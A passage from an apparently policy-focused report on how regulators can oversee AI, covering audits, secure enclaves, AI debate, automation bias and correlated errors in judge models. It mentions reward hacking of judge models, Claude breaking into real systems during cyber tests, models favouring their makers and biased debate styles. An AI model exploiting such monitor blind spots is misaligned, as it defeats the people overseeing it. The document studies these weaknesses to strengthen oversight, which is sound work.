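
The approach is better at proving that a fault exists than at proving that it is rare. Such a search might turn up a dozen dangerous conversations with the health chatbot, but it would not show whether the failure rate is under 1 percent.

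Some faults, such as a model doing safety research slightly worse than it could, are also hard to confirm once found. A model that searches for faults and is rewarded by a judge model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not the fault is real. Transluce partly avoided this problem in its neural network project by scoring each description on how well it predicted the network's real activity.

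Transluce depends mostly on donations and earns about 20 percent of its funding. It releases its tools as open-source software, so an oversight body can keep and inspect its own copy. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, its tool for analysing agents' transcripts, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government testers. Transluce has also done contract work for the EU's AI Office. It has no power over developers, so its tools are useful to a regulator only if the regulator has the access needed to use them and the authority to act on the results.

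### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves developers unaccountable. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that the developer followed them.

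For the health chatbot, a government might set the maximum failure rate at 1 percent. One private regulator might test the chatbot with simulated patients, and another might build software that monitors real conversations. Each would own its tools and have a commercial reason to improve them, because developers would prefer a regulator that achieved the required outcome with less cost and disruption. Developers would pay for this, and the government would supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

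Under the proposal, private regulators could attract specialists whom a public agency cannot afford. But a developer that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. AI tools would make leniency easy to hide, since a private regulator could choose a lenient judge model or raise the threshold for counting a result as a failure.

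Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. It could send every private regulator the same transcripts with known faults and compare how many each one found. That still takes expert staff, so a regulatory market reduces but does not eliminate a government's need for expertise.

### Independent audits of frontier developers

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a system closer to financial auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Independent auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would assess developers' practices against standards. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The public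 could use the level to judge how much confidence to place in a favourable result.

The auditors would bring their own tools and give an opinion, and regulators, insurers or customers would decide how to respond. Payment is a problem here too, because companies usually pay for their own audits and an auditor may not want to lose a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially. Transluce and other evaluators have published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence.

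Parts of this system already exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. They gave METR access to internal models, the models' full reasoning and other non-public information. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

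These arrangements are voluntary. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer Gyges answers no and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is the strongest of his three objections, because more money and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not fix it.

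### Examining confidential material without releasing it

The regulator in the chatbot example needs real conversations to check whether its tests resemble real use, but those conversations contain patients' medical details. The developer will also want to protect its model. The regulator has reason to hide its test questions, because the developer could train the chatbot to answer them.

A secure enclave could protect all three. It is an isolated part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. An audit would work like this:

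1. The two sides agree on a program, such as the regulator's judge model with its instructions, and on what may leave the enclave, such as a table of failures by length of conversation.
2. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and each side checks that it matches the agreed version.
3. Each side sends in its encrypted data and releases the key to that enclave only.
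4. The program runs, and only the agreed table comes out.

The table has to be simple, because a program that could write free text might copy out a patient's history. But a simple table makes disputed results hard to settle. If it shows 40 failures in long conversations, both the developer and the regulator's doctor will want to see them, so somebody will have to read private conversations after all. The auditor's model must also run inside the enclave, which is simplest if the model is open-weight.

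The non-profit OpenMined has piloted the method with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model and public test questions in place of secret ones. The pilot showed that an institute can run a test without either side seeing the other's material, but not that the method works for a frontier model or millions of real transcripts.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, which extracts secrets from such hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. Because the attacker needs physical access to the machine, the regulator's test questions are at risk if the developer hosts it, and the developer's model is at risk if the regulator does.

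Even a perfect enclave can prove only which program ran on which files. It cannot show that the data is complete, because the developer chose the files. If the developer gave the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's records as it created them, the regulator could detect any later deletion, but it could not tell whether the developer had failed to keep some records in the first place.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

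For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

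The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A frontier model could have analysed every sentence of the public version and still rated the monitoring too highly, because the contrary examples were missing.

The reviewers were similarly limited because they worked only from what Anthropic had written, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

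METR had much deeper access for a second project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public report had said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

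The difference matters because developers tie precautions to thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could at least say where a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

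In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. By reading carefully, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A language model with the survey data could probably have caught this mistake too. But METR would likely have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

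Developers sometimes discover what their own searches missed when an outside group requests access. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

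Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed them and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. An outsider with only Anthropic's published reports could not have run either search.

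## Whether AI help makes a non-expert a competent judge

Most officials lack the training of METR's reviewers, but an AI assistant might make up for that lack. Suppose an official has to decide whether a developer's test supports its claim that a new model will not help users write malicious software. Would the official decide correctly more often with an assistant than alone, and could the official tell when the assistant was wrong?

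AI help can make a non-expert more accurate without making them a competent judge. An official who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time will also be right 80 percent of the time. That may be much better than the official would do alone, but the official adds nothing, and a developer that learns where the assistant goes wrong can exploit it. A good experiment therefore compares the assisted person with both the unassisted person and the assistant alone.

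### Advice from one assistant

The closest evidence comes from people who work with complicated public rules every day. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food aid. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. Most saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. The best chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points and the worst by 8.

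The effect of a single suggestion depended on the difficulty of the question. These figures cover the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Let $G$ be the gain from a correct suggestion and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. A chatbot that is right with probability $q$ helps on average if:

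$$q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

On hard questions, $G$ is about 45 points and $L$ about 9, so a chatbot would help even if it were right only one time in six. On easy questions, the numbers are roughly reversed, so it would have to be right about four times in five to help. There were only four easy questions, but it is plausible that an assistant helps most when people know little and does the most harm when they would have been right without it.

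This calculation assumes that people follow a bad chatbot as readily as a good one. The caseworkers more or less did. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also ignored some good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly.

Questioning the assistant helps non-experts somewhat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 members of the public to choose between two answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after questioning an early OpenAI model. The model's first answers were right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

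Each participant had one question on which the model's first answer was wrong. In 72 of those 192 cases, the participant still got it right. Sometimes this was luck, since the model gave the correct answer when asked again. But in 40 of the 192 cases, about one in five, the participant exposed the error through cross-examination, by drawing out a contradiction or piecing the answer together from several replies. In a second experiment, participants who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

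AI advice can make people more confident even as it makes them less accurate. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, which the AI model usually got wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the model's advice cut accuracy from 27 to 9 percent and raised confidence from 30 to 76 percent. The share of people who said "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 percent. The researchers chose these questions because AI fails on them, so the drop in accuracy doesn't indicate how often officials would get bad advice. But an official examining a new kind of AI system may well ask about things the assistant's training data didn't cover.

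### Hearing both sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, because the opposing system can win by pointing out the flaw. In the malware example, one model would argue that the developer's test was sound and the other that it was not.

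Early results depended on how much of the material the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate improved judges' answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judges could see all the material. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding the right passage, rather than from better checking. Finding the right passage would still help an official with 600,000 unread pages, but it would be less useful to one who has read the key page and cannot understand it.

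More recent experiments used judges who already held opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease. After a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. When a single copy advised them, arguing for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When the single copy argued against a judge who was initially right, the judge switched to the wrong answer in just over half of the sessions.

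Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 50 percent.

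Even so, 57.6 percent is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group had only about 90 judges, so the true figure could plausibly be from 47 to 67 percent. Other judges heard a debate on one question and then answered a related one, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance. An official who settles one dispute with the help of a debate may therefore be no better at judging the next.

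Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Group discussion after a debate brought no further improvement. An oversight body could easily copy this by having three officials write down their verdicts before they meet.

Both studies compared debate with a single adviser that the researchers made argue for the wrong answer half the time. A good assistant would be wrong much less often, so the comparison unfairly favours debate. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. Debate may therefore be most useful as protection against a bad adviser.

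AI debate also has weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit common biases, without changing the underlying evidence. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong, and only 30 percent of participants identified which side it was. The order of speakers mattered more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so its effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

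An official may also not need a full debate. Elasky and colleagues had AI models judge solutions to programming and logic problems, and added a second model to criticise each solution. In three of five pairings, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. With only five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a rule, but an official could easily use this approach by asking a second model for its objections and then looking up the pages it cites.

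The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. It beat debate by 6.3 percent for the weakest AI judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

### When the gap in ability grows

A more capable adviser can make a weak judge less accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite a second finding by Khan's team that judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers, including when those advisers argued for the wrong answer, so the judges' accuracy fell.

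Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap. They rated AI models on the Elo scale from chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

$$P(\text{weaker wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{strong}} - E_{\text{weak}})/400}}$$

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 51 percent of the time. For debate, the researchers estimated that the best chain across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, and less often against stronger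 systems.

More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters won no more often. Improving the judge was therefore worthwhile. But all the judges were AI models, and the release of a new model does not make a human official more capable.

AI models are also good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their topics, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems seemed to have an advantage because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

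The persuasiveness of AI systems makes a fluent, detailed explanation a weak sign of truth. It does not show that the systems mislead, since people can also be persuaded by true information. But an official who finds an assistant's account of a safety test convincing has learned little about the test. The official would have much better evidence if the developer's raw results matched the account.

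### How officials treat machine advice

People who rely too much on a machine can follow its wrong advice or overlook a problem it did not flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

People acting as public officials do not always defer to an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to play school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. A numerical score and a written evaluation pointed to different teachers. When participants believed an algorithm had produced the score, 11.5 percent followed it, compared with 11.9 percent when they believed it came from consultants. Most trusted the written evaluation,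 although they had read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

In a second experiment, 904 citizens followed the score more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether the score came from an algorithm or a person. Neither bias appeared in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were on their guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when checking childcare benefits.

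The result is reassuring about advice that visibly conflicts with other evidence, as it did in this experiment, where the conflicting evaluation appeared right beside the score. But an official who reads an AI summary of a long filing will not see the page that contradicts the summary unless they look for it.

Officials can also trust a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An earlier review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), noted that police had followed incorrect algorithmic advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm. US judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but usually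 made worse decisions when they did. Telling officials to be more sceptical would therefore not be enough, because they also need to be able to tell which advice is wrong.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may also increase over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduces it. An AI regulator reads complex files under deadlines, but may have to defend its decision in court.

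*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that suggests two improvements. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Explanations also reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task, but can otherwise increase it. For example, if an assistant quotes the sentence in which a developer admits that a test failed, an official can check the quotation in seconds. But the official may have no way to check an explanation of why a statistical method is valid, and may simply feel better informed after reading it.

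### From the laboratory to a regulator's office

These experiments may understate how much assistance can help an official. Recchia's participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and most of the judges were members of the public working alone. An official can spend weeks on a case, consult colleagues and demand more evidence. The assistant may also be most useful for suggesting questions, a benefit none of these experiments measured. An official who has never designed an experiment could learn from it to ask why the developer tested its model only in English. The developer's reply would be new evidence, whether or not the assistant was right.

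In other ways the laboratory task is easier than a regulator's. Most questions had two possible answers, one known to be correct. A regulator often has to decide whether a precaution is good enough, a question on which experts may disagree. The developer also chooses much of the evidence and can pay specialists to present it well. Officials may never find out that they were wrong, so they have little chance to learn when to trust the tool.

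The lack of feedback is probably the most serious of these differences. Brazil's bank supervisors soon learned whether an alert was right when they followed it up, but an AI regulator that wrongly accepts a safety claim may not discover the mistake for years.

### Whether the skill of checking fades

An official who uses an assistant every day might also become worse at working without one. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which followed experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this evidence: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed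 in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

Experiments on learning point in the same direction but cover short periods. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave some of 52 programmers AI help with unfamiliar software. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those who had help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, especially if they used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. How much they still reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like Shen and Tamkin's do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

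Many officials who examine AI systems start without the skill to do it unaided, and relying on an AI assistant may keep them from acquiring it. A recruit who starts every file from the assistant's summary, for example, may never learn to read a safety report.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a way to test whether people get worse at finding errors themselves after relying on a checking tool. An organisation would give the tool to its teams in random order, so that some had used it for longer than others. It would then take the tool away for a test and count how many planted errors each team found. A separate random group would get extra training, to show whether practice prevents a decline. An oversight body that already plants faults in files to measure its software could use the same files to test its staff.

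## Errors shared by the judging model and the judged model

An official who cannot check a judge model's verdict might get a verdict from a second model. This helps only if the second model is likely to detect what the first one missed.

A judge model can make three kinds of error that depend on which model it is judging. It may give higher scores to text like its own, which researchers call self-preference. It may favour models from the developer that built it. It may also miss a fault because both models have the same gap in their knowledge. For example, a judge that wrongly classifies a drug dose as safe will approve a health chatbot that recommends that dose, however strict it is about everything else. All three errors can occur without bad intent by a developer and without models deliberately protecting one another.

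### Judges that prefer their own text

In an early test of self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between their own news summaries and ones written by people or other models, without telling them who wrote which. All three tended to prefer their own. Quality alone cannot explain this, because two judges that each prefer their own summary cannot both have written the better one. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the two weaker models to recognise their own text better, their preference for it increased correspondingly.

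In a larger test, current models also favoured their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places.

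Some of that gap may come from medical content rather than style. A model that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it when writing answers and approve of it when judging them. Because the measure compares judges with one another and not with doctors, it cannot distinguish a preference for familiar prose from a consistent medical opinion, right or wrong.

Software tests have known answers, so they can reveal a judging model's mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time. But when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. The bias likely arises because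 a model that misreads a task when writing code misreads it again when checking. A regulator that knew only the 97 percent figure would not know that the errors were concentrated on one company's product.

Other studies find much less self-preference after controlling for alternative explanations. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. Controlling for this uncertainty removed almost 99 percent of the effect on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference on general-knowledge questions.

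In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference with a task that removed writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored one another's picks. When the scoring was blind, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the picks and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Picks labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than picks labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. An oversight body can easily avoid this effect by deleting model names from transcripts before a judge model reads them.

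### Judges that favour the same developer

A judging model can still favor answers from another model by the same developer, even when it never judges its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of older open-weight models. Judges saw answers from related models but never their own. Each family's answers still won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from a related model was also about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61 percent. Familiar wording may therefore explain most of the preference.

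*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), the study closest to an oversight body's work, found almost no bias among judging models toward their own model family. It tested how models behave under pressure, for instance when a user insists on praise for a hopeless business plan. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 450 of the transcripts on a scale of 1 to 5. All three gave Claude models higher scores than other models, Claude by 0.34 points, GPT-5.2 by 0.39 and Gemini by 0.35. After an adjustment for each judge's strictness, the remaining bias was 0.01 points.

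However, the judges differed in strictness. Claude gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, against a pass mark of 4. A regulator that used Claude to test one company's product and GPT-5.2 to test another's would treat the two companies unequally, even if neither judge favoured either company.

Other recent tests also found little favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family, and *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, found no overall sign that GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's models. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), an OpenAI judge and an Anthropic judge working from written criteria were both very slightly more lenient towards the other company's model. But five of the six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) preferred their own answers. The effect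 varies with the judge and the task, so an oversight body would have to measure it on its own transcripts.

Models may also favor the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were measurably gentler about their own company's controversies. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. This bias matters more when an official asks a model to summarize complaints against a developer than when the official asks it to score an anonymous transcript.

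### Two reviewers that miss the same faults

Unlike favouritism, which changes a score, a gap in knowledge shared by both models leaves nothing in the record for an official to notice. The judging model accepts the judged model's error, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

Imagine two reviewers that each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If not, the rate also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their misses, which is 0 for independent reviewers and, when their error rates are equal, 1 for reviewers that always miss the same faults:

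$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.2$ and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12 percent. For 1,000 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 200:

| Correlation of misses | Second reviewer catches, of the 200 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still cuts the number of missed faults from 200 to 120. But a regulator that treats the second reviewer as independent will expect only 40 missed faults.

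The second reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its independence. The regulator might replace that reviewer with one from another developer whose misses correlate at only 0.2 with the first reviewer's. If the new reviewer misses 40 percent of faults, the two together miss about 12 percent, the same as before.

### Why a different brand can make the same mistakes

An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider comparison, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers (0.42) as among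 Google's Gemini models (0.40).

Some of these shared errors may only be apparent, because a wrong label in the answer key makes every judge that answered correctly look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 percent of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker open-weight models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and a few bad labels would matter more for judges that make few mistakes.

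*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. Sharing a developer raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 on a second data set. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

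Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity that allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often anyway:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would, by chance, both be right on 64 percent and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

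Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade 39 models' answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models resembled each other more than those of weaker models did, even when the models came from different developers. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers say they do not establish cause.

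Nobody has fully explained why models make similar errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and Pombal and colleagues note that some models also learn from other models' output. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that it slightly reduced the correlation between errors in small models. Difficult questions also explain little of the similarity.

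Not all models produce similar results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's results over 62 tasks, while the other models it tested averaged 0.90 with one another. A regulator could therefore find two models that complement each other, but it would have to test them rather than infer this from their names.

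### What a panel of judges adds

The obvious remedy is a panel of judges from several developers. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. If the three judge models in CAISI's cheating detector were that correlated, averaging their scores would improve accuracy less than averaging the scores of three independent judges.

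Using a larger panel of judging models does not solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

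A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. An oversight body should therefore treat a single model's disagreement as a reason to read the file, rather than accept the majority's answer.

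Weaker models may be useful on a judging panel because their errors differ from those of stronger models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent in independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority verdict was right 91.5 percent of the time, less than the 93.3 percent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved without the small models.

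Panels of judges from different model families reduce favouritism more than they reduce shared errors. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used open-weight models' internal activity to train simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly with a second type of classifier.

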